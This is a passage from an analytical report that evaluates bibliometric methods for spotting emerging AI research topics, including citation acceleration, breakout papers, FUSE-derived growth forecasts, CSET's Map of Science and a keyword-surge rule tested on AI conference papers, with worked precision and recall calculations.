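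Most of these examples are about other fields using AI, and the 2024 edition shows the same pattern. It includes no emerging front in information science, the area closest to AI research, but it has one on generative AI in education and one on recognising crops and their diseases with deep transfer learning. Transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one task to another, was already an established technique. The crop front consisted of five core papers with 150 citations in total. It is evidence that agricultural researchers had adopted an AI method, but not that the method had improved.

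This pattern may arise partly because Clarivate's fronts come from a database of journal articles, while AI researchers publish much of their important work at conferences or as preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

### Citation acceleration

Citation acceleration measures whether attention to a research front is growing faster than the field, while total citations measure only how much attention the front has received.

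Suppose a new paper receives 10, 30 and 80 citations in three successive years, while citations across its field grow by 30% a year. Dividing the second year's count by 1.3 and the third year's by 1.3², or 1.69, adjusts for that growth, using the first year as the baseline. The table compares this paper with an invented paper on a standard method.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
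| New paper, citations received | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| New paper, adjusted | 10 | 23 | 47 |
| Standard method, citations received | 100 | 130 | 169 |
| Standard method, adjusted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two papers look similar before adjustment, because the new one gained 70 citations a year and the standard method gained 69. After adjustment, the new paper's citations still more than quadrupled, while the standard method's only kept pace with its field.

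The word "acceleration" can mislead here because the new paper's percentage growth slowed even as it gained more citations each year than the year before. Its adjusted citations grew by 131% in the second year and by 105% in the third. Analysts should say whether they are reporting percentage growth or the number of citations gained. They should also set a minimum citation count, as they do when ranking topics by growth.

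The result also depends on the choice of field. If the analyst compared the new paper with all of science, and citations there grew by 5% a year, the adjusted figures would be 10, 29 and 73. With that slower growth as the baseline, citations to even the standard method would seem to be accelerating, as would citations to almost any ordinary AI paper.

Some published indicators that sound similar don't show whether a field is new or growing. To choose fronts for closer study, the Academy's analysts divide a front's citations by its number of core papers and by the number of years over which the citing papers appeared. A single core paper with 30 citations in each of three years would get the same score as one with 10, 30 and 50, although only the second is growing. The publisher Elsevier ranks about 96,000 topics by "prominence", which its *热点研究方向* describes as a measure of momentum. Prominence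 combines recent citations, recent page views and the average citation rate of the journals. A group of topics on image segmentation, deep neural networks and object detection scored 100, with 323,250 publications since 2021, because the area is large and active, although it is hardly new.

### Papers that break out early

Researchers can also look for single papers that attract an unusual pattern of citations soon after publication. Winnink, Tijssen and van Raan call these "breakout" papers in *Searching for new breakthroughs in science*. They studied well-known discoveries, including graphene, an HIV drug target and the role of the protein ubiquitin, and turned the citation patterns they found into five rules.

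Winnink and colleagues then applied the rules to papers from 1990 to 1994. They started with 2.7 million papers and kept those in the top 10% of their discipline by citations in their first two years. For comparison, they ran an older method by Sidney Redner that picks out highly cited papers using all the citations they have ever received. It selected 6,150 papers. The table gives the results with disciplines defined by journal category.

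| Pattern | Main requirement | Papers flagged | Also selected by Redner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influx of researchers | At least 52 more lead authors cite the paper by the end of year three than by the end of year one | 3,544 | 2,119 |
| Spread across disciplines | More than 9 disciplines cite it within one year, 17 within two and 24 within three | 1,276 | 943 |
| Close-knit group | 90% of citations in the first two years come from the discoverers' own circle | 577 | 0 |
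| Move into applications | It draws mainly on basic science, but at least 49 papers cite it within two years and most of them are applied | 264 | 8 |
| Research niche | Many of the papers that cite it also cite closely related work | 19 | 13 |

Some papers met more than one rule, so the total was 4,946. The rules for close-knit groups and applications found papers that Redner's method almost entirely missed, which makes them a useful addition to a ranking by citations, though it doesn't show that they select better papers.

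To see whether the flagged papers mattered, Winnink and colleagues checked them against Nobel Prizes. Eight prizes rested on work published in those five years, and the rules had flagged at least one founding paper for five of them. The rules also flagged all 11 eligible papers on *Nature*'s list of the 100 most cited papers ever, but this is weaker evidence because it uses citations to check a method based on citations.

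The direct comparison with Redner's method is harder to interpret. Redner's method selected 36 of the 60 papers in the test set, but Winnink and colleagues had built that set from the most cited papers their own rules had flagged. The rules' combined score was therefore 60 out of 60 by design. The comparison shows that the methods overlap, but not which one finds more breakthroughs. The version of Redner's method they used also can't give early warning, because it counted citations from long after publication.

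The rules are better at narrowing a search than at identifying breakthroughs. They flagged fewer than one in 500 of the original papers, but that still left about a thousand a year, most of which have no Nobel Prize or similar distinction to confirm their importance. The number flagged also depends on how the analyst defines a discipline. When Winnink and colleagues used clusters of papers instead of journal categories, and lowered the thresholds to match, the rule for spread across disciplines flagged 13,477 papers, up from 1,276.

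Fixed thresholds are a further problem in AI, because attracting 52 new lead authors is much easier in a field that has grown several times over. An office would need to raise the threshold as AI research grows, for the same reason that it adjusts citation acceleration.

Winnink and colleagues say experts have to judge whether a breakout is a breakthrough, since citations show only that a paper drew a response. In 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons reported nuclear fusion at room temperature, and many of the researchers who cited them did so to dispute the claim. Famous authors also tend to receive more credit than others for similar work, and publicity can add citations.

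Fraud and serious errors may come to light only after a paper has been flagged. Journals take an average of 26 to 47 months to retract a paper, depending on the reason, while the rules are applied after 24 to 36 months. Even after a retraction, only 8% of the papers that cite the work mention the retraction. Winnink and colleagues recommend checking every flagged paper for retractions, but an office would have to repeat the check for years.

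### Citation delay and sleeping beauties

Some important papers attract little notice at first. Van Raan named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004. For example, a physicist calculated the properties of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 1947, but researchers did not isolate it and test the predictions until 2004. Two of them won a Nobel Prize in 2010. In AI, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, a design for processing sequences such as speech, in 1997. Most of its citations came after companies and researchers adopted it widely in the 2010s.

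A rule based on the first three years of citations can't find a paper that nobody cites in those years. Winnink and colleagues argue that they miss few breakout papers as a result. In a small follow-up study of papers that showed a breakout pattern within their first ten years, almost 92% did so in the first year. Also running the search from a year later would have found another 6.4%. This suggests that delays of a year or two are a minor problem, but the study left out papers that go unnoticed for more than a decade. It also counted only papers that eventually attracted a burst of citations, so it doesn't measure how many important ideas spread without one.

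A more basic objection to using citations to measure emergence is that they detect new technologies late. They are usually even later than paper counts, because other researchers have to take up a piece of work and publish their own before they can cite it. Experts are also slow to reach a settled verdict. Winnink and colleagues cite an analysis of Nobel Prizes awarded after 1985, which found that only 15% of those in physics and 9% of those in medicine came within ten years of the discovery.

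Delays add up in Clarivate's annual reports. The 2025 edition, published in December 2025, covered papers from 2019 to 2024. It listed medical uses of ChatGPT as an emerging front three years after OpenAI released the chatbot. Performance on Epoch AI's index began to improve faster in April 2024, but the 2024 edition covered papers only through 2023. The 2025 edition was the first that could include research published after that change, and it came out 20 months after the change began. Monthly updates shorten the wait for a report, but core papers still need time to reach the top 1% by citations.

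The objection applies most strongly to methods that count citations received. Coupling and direct citation can use the references in new papers, so they can reveal a cluster within months, before most of its papers have been cited. At that stage, the cluster shows only that several teams are building on the same work. An office could flag it and use citations from the next two years to check whether researchers outside those teams have taken up the results.

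## Forecasting which research communities will grow

Forecasts of growth could help an office with limited staff decide which clusters of papers to keep watching. One long-running effort to produce them began in a US intelligence programme and led to the Map of Science, a free website where Georgetown University marks the research clusters it expects to grow unusually fast.

### FUSE and the storm standard

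The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2017, it ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). The programme aimed to develop automated ways of assessing emerging technologies from published papers and patents (IARPA, 2011). At the time, analysts searched for topics they had already chosen, and reviewing one technical area could take months. Murdick (2010), in *FUSE Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, described a system that would cover every technical area in under 24 hours of computing, rank the most important ones first, and let analysts inspect the evidence behind each choice.

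Murdick, the programme's founding manager, based the original targets on expert opinion. Experts would review the areas at the top of each queue, and to meet the targets, a system needed them to judge more than 60% of those areas worth a closer look by the middle of the programme and more than 80% later. A system could meet these targets by finding topics that experts considered interesting, whether or not those topics later grew.

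*ARBITER* (Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, 2013), by one of the FUSE teams, treated each field as a network of people, funders, organisations, documents and terms. The team considered a field emerging if its network was becoming more robust, meaning better able to survive the loss of important members. In the first phase, they compared many possible indicators of this with experts' answers to three questions: whether a community of practice existed, whether anyone had demonstrated a practical application, and whether scientists were debating the concept. The answers covered eight technologies, including DNA microarrays and cold fusion, in six five-year periods from 1981 to 2010.

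That makes at most 48 combinations of technology and period for each question, a small number for choosing among so many indicators. The comparison also tested how well the indicators described the past. In the second phase, Babko-Malaya and colleagues turned to predicting which documents, terms, authors and organisations would become prominent.

According to Klavans, Murdick and colleagues, the programme's main difficulty was defining and measuring performance defensibly. Researchers tried comparing their rankings with expert opinion and with the later use of technical terms. But small counts produced huge growth rates, results depended on the threshold they chose for "emerging", and future information leaked into the training data.

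The programme adopted the storm-forecasting standard of one-third precision, one-half recall and a CSI of 25%, so that users would have a familiar benchmark. People know that storm warnings are often wrong but still act on them.

The comparison explains why a forecast with many false alarms can be useful, but it doesn't show that 25% precision is the right standard for research. A false alarm about a research topic may take an analyst a day of reading, whereas a false storm warning can close a city. An office with time for the reading might accept a much lower precision to miss fewer growing topics.

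### How the model defines growth

Earlier forecasting studies usually looked at a few chosen topics. Klavans and colleagues made a yes-or-no forecast for every research community in Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, for each of many years, which came to well over a million forecasts. They used two maps of science based on direct citation, one built from papers published up to 2012 and the other from papers up to 2018, each with roughly 100,000 communities.

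The forecasts concern "exceptional growth", which means that a community's publication share grows by more than 8% a year:

annual growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them) − 1

The target year is three years after the forecast. The peak year is the year, up to the forecast, when the community's share was highest. Measuring from the peak prevents a recovery from counting as new growth. For example, one community peaked in 2012, lost about a tenth of its share by 2014, and then grew by 14.8% a year until 2017. Measured from its peak, it grew by only 6.3% a year, so it did not qualify.

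The threshold of 8% growth in share comes from business portfolio analysis, which traditionally treats revenue growth above 10% as high. Total publications grow by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share corresponds to roughly 10% growth in papers.

The threshold for "exceptional" growth is lower than the word suggests. A community that is at its peak when the forecast is made needs to increase its share by only 26% in three years, or about 8% a year. Gracia's test on PubMed, by contrast, required the number of papers to triple. Since the share is a proportion of all scientific papers, an AI community may also qualify just by growing as fast as AI research overall, which is expanding quickly.

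### Four indicators and a score

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators with probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They added indicators one at a time and stopped at four because a fifth made little difference.

| Indicator | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 1 / (forecast year − peak year + 1), which is 1 for a community at its peak and 0.5 a year later | 0.292 |
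| Paper recency | The average of 1 / (age + 1) for the community's papers from the past ten years | 0.473 |
| Change in reference recency | How far the community has shifted towards citing newer work, compared with its own ten-year average | 0.100 |
| Top-journal papers | The number of papers in 250 leading journals in the forecast year, on a logarithmic scale | 0.113 |

They standardised the indicators so that each value shows how many standard deviations a community is above or below the average, and then combined them:

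score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper recency + 0.100 × change in reference recency + 0.113 × top-journal papers

In 2014, the highest-scoring computing community on the 2012 map worked on software-defined networks, in which central software controls how data moves. Its score was 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80.

Nearly 90% of that total comes from stage and paper recency, which are both high when a community has been growing recently, so the score mostly measures momentum. It can identify growing communities that are likely to keep growing, but it includes little information that could predict growth before it starts. The change in reference recency could reveal a mature community that has begun to build on a new discovery, but it has the smallest weight.

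Klavans and colleagues expected existing communities to be informative because, they argue, new discoveries often spread first through groups that already have the right skills and equipment. When physicists found a practical way to make graphene in 2004, graphite researchers could use it immediately, and others moved over from carbon nanotubes. New communities, such as those working on graphene batteries, formed later.

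### Results for 2014

The table shows how the score performed in five of the nine fields when Klavans and colleagues used the 2012 map to forecast growth from 2014 to 2017. It includes only communities with at least 20 papers in 2014.

| Field | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 45.9% | 68.3% |
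| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Politics, law, economics and management | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the storm standard. The computing figures give a CSI of about 35%, and flagged communities were about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as computing communities in general. Results were better still in the discipline covering computer vision and language, with 50.8% precision and 76.7% recall. Klavans and colleagues suggest that signals from popular media and the internet might work better for politics and the other social subjects.

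Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing communities grew exceptionally. Research on the internet of things, which connects everyday devices to the internet, grew by 54.8% a year, and research on software-defined networks grew by 45.9%. Detecting events from Twitter posts only just qualified, at 9.3%. The other two communities did not qualify. Research on monitoring the electricity use of household appliances grew by 4.4% a year, and research on the energy efficiency of mobile networks shrank by 1.0%.

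The method met the standard only when Klavans and colleagues excluded small communities. With every community included, the CSI was below 25% on both maps in every year they tested. Part of the problem is that a community that goes from five papers to seven counts as growing exceptionally. Users also said they had little interest in communities with fewer than 20 papers a year. The exclusion is reasonable for an office that wants to know which established topics will expand, but early warning often concerns topics that are still small, where the evidence for the method is weakest.

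### What the test leaves out

To calculate these results, Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at 1.5 times the number of communities that grew exceptionally. They chose this ratio to match the storm standard, since catching half of all storms with warnings that are right a third of the time takes 1.5 warnings per storm. But a forecaster in 2014 could not have known how many communities would grow exceptionally by 2017.

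This choice also fixes recall at 1.5 times precision. If 100 communities grow, the method always flags 150, so 60 hits give a precision of 40% and a recall of 60%. A field that meets one half of the storm standard therefore automatically meets the other, and reporting both figures makes one success look like two.

Suppose an office used the same ranking but expected 200 communities to grow, so it flagged 300 and found 75 of the 100 that did. Its recall would rise to 75%, but its precision would fall to 25%. Its CSI would fall from 32% (60 hits from 150 flags) to 23%, below the standard. A mistake of this size is plausible, because for computing in 2014, the 2012 map has 172 communities that grew exceptionally and the 2018 map has 253.

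The weights also come from the period they were tested on. Klavans and colleagues estimated them from forecasts for 2013 and 2014, using growth up to 2017, and then applied them to the 2014 forecasts in the table. Nobody could have had those weights in 2014, but this probably had only a small effect on accuracy, because a model with four weights can't fit much of the noise in 161,660 cases.

It helps to compare the four-indicator score with a simpler rule as well as with chance. The rule flags every community that is at its highest share so far. In the 2013 data on the 2012 map, it would have flagged 5,397 communities with at least 20 papers, of which 967 went on to grow exceptionally. Only 210 others of that size did. The rule would therefore have had a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. It scores 22% on the 2018 map for forecasts made in 2015. The four-indicator score does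 better, but much of its success is because growing communities often keep growing.

Results for a single topic also depend on where the algorithm draws the topic's boundaries. Software-defined networks grew by 45.9% a year on the 2012 map but by 24.7% on the 2018 map over the same period. On the 2018 map, only six of the ten highest-scoring computing communities for 2014 grew exceptionally, even though the map used later citations to help place papers. Two of the other four had no clear theme, and the people labelling them could only call them "general computing" and "general image processing".

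### The unscored forecasts of 2018

The cleanest test is a forecast published before the outcome is known. Klavans and colleagues published such a forecast, listing the ten communities in computer vision and language with the highest scores in 2018. The list included generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images or other data and another tries to tell them from real examples. It also included few-shot learning, in which systems learn a task from a handful of examples, as well as convolutional neural networks, image captioning, word embeddings and hate-speech detection. The communities ranged in size from 53 to 4,238 papers that year.

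They planned to score the list once they had data for 2021, but nobody seems to have published the result. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) describes the data for their next study, which cover 20,747 communities and 81 indicators. However, the forecast year is 2016, so that study was also a test on past data.

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021) again forecast exceptional growth for generative adversarial networks and hate-speech detection, this time from 2020 to 2023. Its agreement with the earlier forecast doesn't show that either was right, especially since both used almost the same formula. The best-known result for individual topics is therefore still the eight correct forecasts out of ten for 2014, which come from a test on past data.

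### The move to the Map of Science

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adapted the method to a larger collection of papers. CSET researchers and the model's original developers combined four databases, including a large Chinese one, and grouped 104.9 million articles into 126,915 clusters, according to *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring clusters among those with at least 20 papers in the previous year. Unlike in the original test, the number of flagged clusters did not depend on future growth.

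The new version kept the weights from the Scopus study instead of estimating new ones, but it replaced one of the indicators. The original indicator measured whether a community had started to cite newer work, while the replacement measured how recently other papers had cited the community. The replacement kept the original indicator's weight of 0.100, although the two measure different things.

The researchers flagged 161 of 600 AI clusters (27%), compared with 3.6% of all eligible clusters. The higher rate for AI may partly reflect the growth of the field as a whole.

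The researchers tested the model on three past periods and built nine maps for each, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The average CSI was 17%, well below the standard for storm forecasts. They attribute the lower score to weaker citation links between the four databases, which make clusters less distinct.

For AI clusters, the average was 19%, but individual results ranged from 8% to 43%. Most of that variation came from the clustering algorithm, which is partly random and groups papers differently each time it runs. A single run could therefore make the model look excellent or poor for AI. An office that uses such a model should repeat the clustering several times and give more weight to topics the model flags in most runs.

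According to CSET (2023), the Map of Science went online in October 2021. Users can filter its clusters by subject, country and past growth, or show only those forecast to have extreme growth, CSET's name for the same 8% threshold. The forecasts shorten the reading list. In one comparison, CSET counted 4,124 AI-related clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but only 597 that were forecast to have extreme growth.

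The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs the map, reports in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* (2026) that the model's precision turned out to be only about 10%. About nine in ten flagged clusters did not grow as forecast, whereas the storm standard allows two in three to fail. CSI can never be higher than precision, so the model's CSI was at most about 10%, compared with 17% in the earlier tests.

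Whether 10% is better than chance depends on the base rate. If 4% of clusters grew exceptionally, as in the Scopus data for larger communities, flagged clusters did so about two and a half times as often as clusters in general. But in the data the Observatory used to develop a replacement model, just under 9% of clusters grew exceptionally. If that was also the base rate for the old forecasts, the old model was hardly better than picking clusters at random.

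At least two things could explain the decline. CSET based the weights on growth between 2013 and 2017 and did not update them, so they may have become outdated. The pandemic also disrupted publishing during some of the forecast periods.

### The 2026 replacement

The Emerging Technology Observatory replaced the four-indicator formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. These include past publication counts, the mix of preprints and review articles, the number of collaborations between countries, and the age of the cluster. The network learned from forecasts for 2015 to 2022, whose outcomes are known. Few clusters grew exceptionally, so the network could have scored well by predicting that none would. To prevent this, the developers repeated the examples of exceptional growth in the training data.

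The developers trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%. They report "huge gains in predictive power" over the older kind of model. The test compares the two methods fairly on the same data, but it probably overstates how well the network will forecast future years.

The training and test clusters cover the same years, so information can leak between the two groups even though no cluster appears in both. Suppose interest in language models increased the growth of many clusters between 2022 and 2025. The network could learn from the training clusters which features went with growth in that period, then recognise the same features in the test clusters. An office making forecasts in 2022 would not have had that information.

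A test closer to real use would separate the data by time. To forecast growth from 2022 to 2025, the developers would train the network only on forecasts from 2019 or earlier, whose outcomes were known by 2022. They would also need to use the clusters as they would have looked in 2022. If the network still did much better than the old model, that would be stronger evidence for relying on the network.

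The new model is also harder to explain. FUSE's planners wanted analysts to be able to follow the evidence behind every alert. The old formula allowed this because anyone could see how much each of the four indicators contributed. The Observatory publishes its code and list of features, but users can't easily tell which combination of 141 features led to a particular flag. Given a precision of 10%, giving up some transparency for accuracy may be sensible if the gains last in real forecasts.

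### New topics in old clusters

Every version of the forecast depends on existing clusters. Only papers more than about 1,000 days old help define these clusters, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its cluster dataset. The Observatory adds newer papers to existing clusters about once a month, but creates new clusters only when it rebuilds the whole dataset. The last rebuild was in 2025, so the newest papers that could shape the current clusters date from around the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

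A topic that appeared after the clusters were formed doesn't have its own cluster yet. Its papers join whichever older clusters they are most closely linked to, and if enough of them join the same one, that cluster will seem to grow. An analyst then has to read the recent papers to find out whether the original topic is expanding or a new one has arrived.

The waiting period makes the clusters more stable, because new papers have few citations and an algorithm can easily misplace them. But the wait also limits how early the map can identify a new research community, whatever the forecasting model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map advises caution about data from the most recent one to two years, and warns that the map omits papers available only in journals based in China.

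Rebuilding the clusters also makes earlier forecasts harder to score. In 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory began to group papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations, which should produce clusters with clearer themes. But the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not match the old ones, according to its *Big changes to the Map of Science*. To score a forecast from 2023, someone would need to keep the old clusters and continue adding papers to them. An office that wants to learn from its forecasts should save the list of papers in each flagged cluster when it makes a forecast, along with the rule for adding new papers.

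### Growth and capability

FUSE aimed to detect new technical capabilities, which Murdick defined partly as the ability to apply knowledge about the world. The later models instead forecast publication share, which is much easier to count but doesn't measure capability.

Clusters in the Map of Science can grow for different reasons. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Red-hot topics in AI research* selected large clusters with rapid recent growth, including research on language models, diagnosing plant diseases, teaching AI in schools and using AI in business. Benchmark scores independently show that language models became more capable. The plant-disease papers, however, may reflect the spread of existing methods, as in Clarivate's crop front, and papers on AI in schools can multiply because language models improved elsewhere.

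A technique can also keep attracting papers after a better one has appeared. Generative adversarial networks had the highest score on the 2018 list. In the early 2020s, diffusion models, which work by gradually removing noise, overtook them as the leading method of generating images. Even if the forecast of more papers was correct, an office that treated it as a forecast of technical leadership would have backed a method that was soon overtaken.

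A list of the highest-scoring communities can also omit a major shift. The top ten computing communities in 2014 included mobile networks and wireless charging for electric cars, but none was about neural networks, although these were transforming AI and one had won the ImageNet contest two years earlier. Some neural network communities may have appeared further down, since more than 250 communities were flagged in total.

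An office can still use growth forecasts to decide what to read first, especially for established topics in computing. It would then need a measure of performance for each topic, so Georgetown researchers have also tried to pair clusters with benchmarks.

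## Testing an early-warning rule on AI conference papers

Much important AI research appears at a few annual conferences, so a method built for them may find new topics that a map of all science groups together. In June 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban tested a simple rule for identifying topics about to surge. They collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision) and three general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Software extracted keywords from the titles and the authors' keyword lists, then merged some variant spellings.

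### Sudden and steady growth

Khanbayov and Kurban argue that major AI topics advance through "topical phase transitions", in which a topic stays marginal for years, then surges at several conferences within one to three years. Their main examples are language models and diffusion models. They contrast these with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and the number of papers rose every year without a sudden jump.

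The table gives their counts. Each share is the count divided by the total number of papers at the five conferences that year, which was 2,445 in 2017, 8,733 in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025.

| Topic | First year compared | Papers that year | Papers in 2025 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2022 | under 340 | 3,720 | under 3.9% to 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 2022 | 128 | 2,101 | 1.5% to 10.6% |
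| Reinforcement learning | 2017 | 138 | 1,202 | 5.6% to 6.1% |

The number of reinforcement learning papers grew 8.7-fold in eight years, but the total number of papers grew 8.1-fold, so the topic's share rose only slightly. Language models and diffusion models grew to a much larger share of the field. However, diffusion's share fell from 11.8% in 2024 to 10.6% in 2025, even though the number of diffusion papers rose from 1,696 to 2,101.

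A steady share can also hide a change in what researchers do. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that reinforcement learning grew faster in 2024 and 2025 because researchers had begun using it to train language models, including for reasoning. An office looking only for sudden surges could have missed this change because the new work was still called reinforcement learning.

### The rule

Khanbayov and Kurban started from five past surges: transformers (the network design behind most language models), diffusion models, large language models, and two methods of reconstructing 3D scenes from images, called neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. About two years typically passed between a topic's first appearance at scale and its surge. Their rule flags a topic that meets all four of these criteria:

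- **Recency:** it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- **Acceleration:** its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent intervals.
- **Spread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Scale:** it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

A topic "explodes" if its count reaches at least three times the 2022 level in any year from 2023 to 2025. This threshold depends on the growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids that dependence. The five conferences accepted 2.27 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the count for a topic with a constant share would have risen by the same factor. To triple by 2025, a topic needed to raise its share by only 32%, or about 10% a year. That is close to the 8% a year that Klavans and colleagues called exceptional, although they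 measured shares of all science.

The fixed limits on scale have a similar problem, because a topic with 300 papers made up 3.4% of the total in 2022 but 1.5% in 2025. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* warns that a fixed paper count is a risky test of novelty, since the right number depends on the field and the size of the dataset.

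### Results on 223 topics

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the rule to the 223 topics that had at least 10 papers in 2022.

| | Exploded in 2023–2025 | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged in 2022** | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| **Not flagged** | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| **Total** | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Precision was 19 of 71, or 27%, and recall was 19 of 30, or 63%. The base rate was 30 of 223, or 13.5%. Khanbayov and Kurban do not give a CSI, but it follows from the table:

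CSI = 19 / (19 + 52 + 11) = 23%

This is just below the 25% threshold borrowed from storm forecasting, and two more hits would have put it above. About one in four of the 71 flagged topics exploded, compared with one in seven on the full list. Picking 71 topics at random would have caught nine or ten explosions instead of 19. The rule shortens an analyst's list by two-thirds while keeping nearly two-thirds of the topics that exploded.

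With only 71 flags, the precision is uncertain. If the topics were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 38%, but some probably overlap. The study's ranking of popular topics has separate entries for "large language model" and "large language models", and for "diffusion model" and "diffusion models". If the test used the same labels, a single surge could have counted as two hits.

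Khanbayov and Kurban compare the rule only with the base rate, so their results don't show how much each criterion contributes. Recency or acceleration alone might have done almost as well. In Gracia's test on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, much of his detector's success came from restricting the candidates before ranking them. An average of 1.8 out of 120 randomly chosen topics surged, but the average rose to 26.7 when he drew the 120 only from topics eligible for the detector's list.

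### False alarms and misses

According to Khanbayov and Kurban, most of the false alarms were topics that were growing fast in 2022 and then plateaued. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, as did causal inference. Contrastive learning, which trains on pairs of similar and dissimilar examples, reached 2.1 times its 2022 count, and offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times.

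"Plateau" is a misleading description of the two topics that reached 2.5. Since the field grew 2.27-fold at most, their share at the peak was at least 10% higher than in 2022. Because they did not triple, the test counts them as failures, just like a topic that disappeared. An office scoring its own forecasts could avoid this by recording how far each topic's share rose or fell.

The 11 misses include interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both terms failed the recency criterion because they had appeared in the data before 2020. But causal inference passed, although statisticians have worked on it for decades. The criterion measures when a label became common at these conferences, which can differ from when the idea was new.

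Dropping the recency criterion would catch old topics that revive, but it would also add false alarms. An office could keep a separate list of established topics with sudden growth and see over a few years whether the list is useful enough to justify the time spent reading it.

### How clean the test was

Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they tuned the rule's criteria on the five surges that inspired it, some of which came from the test period. Papers on language models took off in 2023, diffusion papers rose from 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023, and 3D Gaussian splatting emerged in 2024. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they state that they set the thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, and so designed the rule before seeing the outcomes.

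This is a form of leakage. Even if every number came from the early data, the researchers chose what to measure while knowing which topics had succeeded. For example, spread across conferences seems an obvious criterion to someone who has already seen language model papers at a computer vision conference.

Counting the surges that inspired the rule probably has a modest direct effect on its score. Suppose four of the 19 hits were labels for those surges. Without them, precision would fall to 15 of 67, or 22%, and the base rate would fall to 12%, so the rule would still do nearly twice as well as chance. The indirect effect, through the choice of criteria, is harder to estimate, and only a forecast published before the outcome can remove it.

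The recall figure also excludes topics with fewer than 10 papers in 2022, so a topic that arrived later and then surged counts as neither a hit nor a miss. This leaves out many of the cases that matter most for early warning. Of the ten topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight in their 2025 data, eight had fewer than 10 papers two years earlier.

### The topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

The rule flagged 126 topics in the 2025 data. If it is as precise as it was in the test, about 34 of them will triple by 2028. The table lists the ten that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight, with the yearly count each would need to reach to triple.

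| Topic | Subject | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Needed to triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal LLMs | Language models that also handle images or sound | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Reasoning | Working through a problem in steps | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Looking up documents before answering | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| LLM agents | Carrying out tasks with tools | 12 | 51 | 153 |
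| Video generation | Producing video from text or images | 20 | 84 | 252 |
| World models | Predicting how an environment will change | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Flow matching | A relative of diffusion models | 30 | 118 | 354 |
| State space models | An alternative to transformers for long sequences | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out a network's internal mechanisms | 27 | 100 | 300 |
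| Scaling laws | How performance changes with size, data and computing | 19 | 63 | 189 |

All of these grew far faster than the conferences, which accepted 37.5% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. But some of the growth may come from changes in how papers are labelled. The study has no papers under "reasoning" in 2023, although AI researchers have worked on reasoning since the field began. The rule also flagged "agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system" as separate topics, which an office would need to merge before counting hits.

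Khanbayov and Kurban also expect reasoning to become a dominant topic by 2026 or 2027, with perhaps 500 or more papers a year. Exactly 500 would still fall short of the 648 needed to count as an explosion. That threshold is high because reasoning was already a large topic when the rule flagged it.

The first 2026 proceedings point in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorted 5,410 ICLR posters into overlapping categories and found that 28.3% concerned agents or their security, 25.8% concerned multimodal work, and 24.6% concerned reasoning or test-time compute (extra computing while a model works on an answer). The last category contains 1,330 posters, six times as many as the reasoning papers Khanbayov and Kurban counted at all five conferences in 2025. But the category is much broader than their keyword, and the blog has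 no matching count for 2025, so comparing the two numbers does not measure growth.

However, none of the ten topics is among the eight most frequent exact keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Five of the eight are versions of "large language model", two are "reinforcement learning" capitalized differently, and one is "benchmark". This shows how much the result depends on merging labels, but it doesn't count against the forecast, because a topic such as world models could triple without coming near the top of the list.

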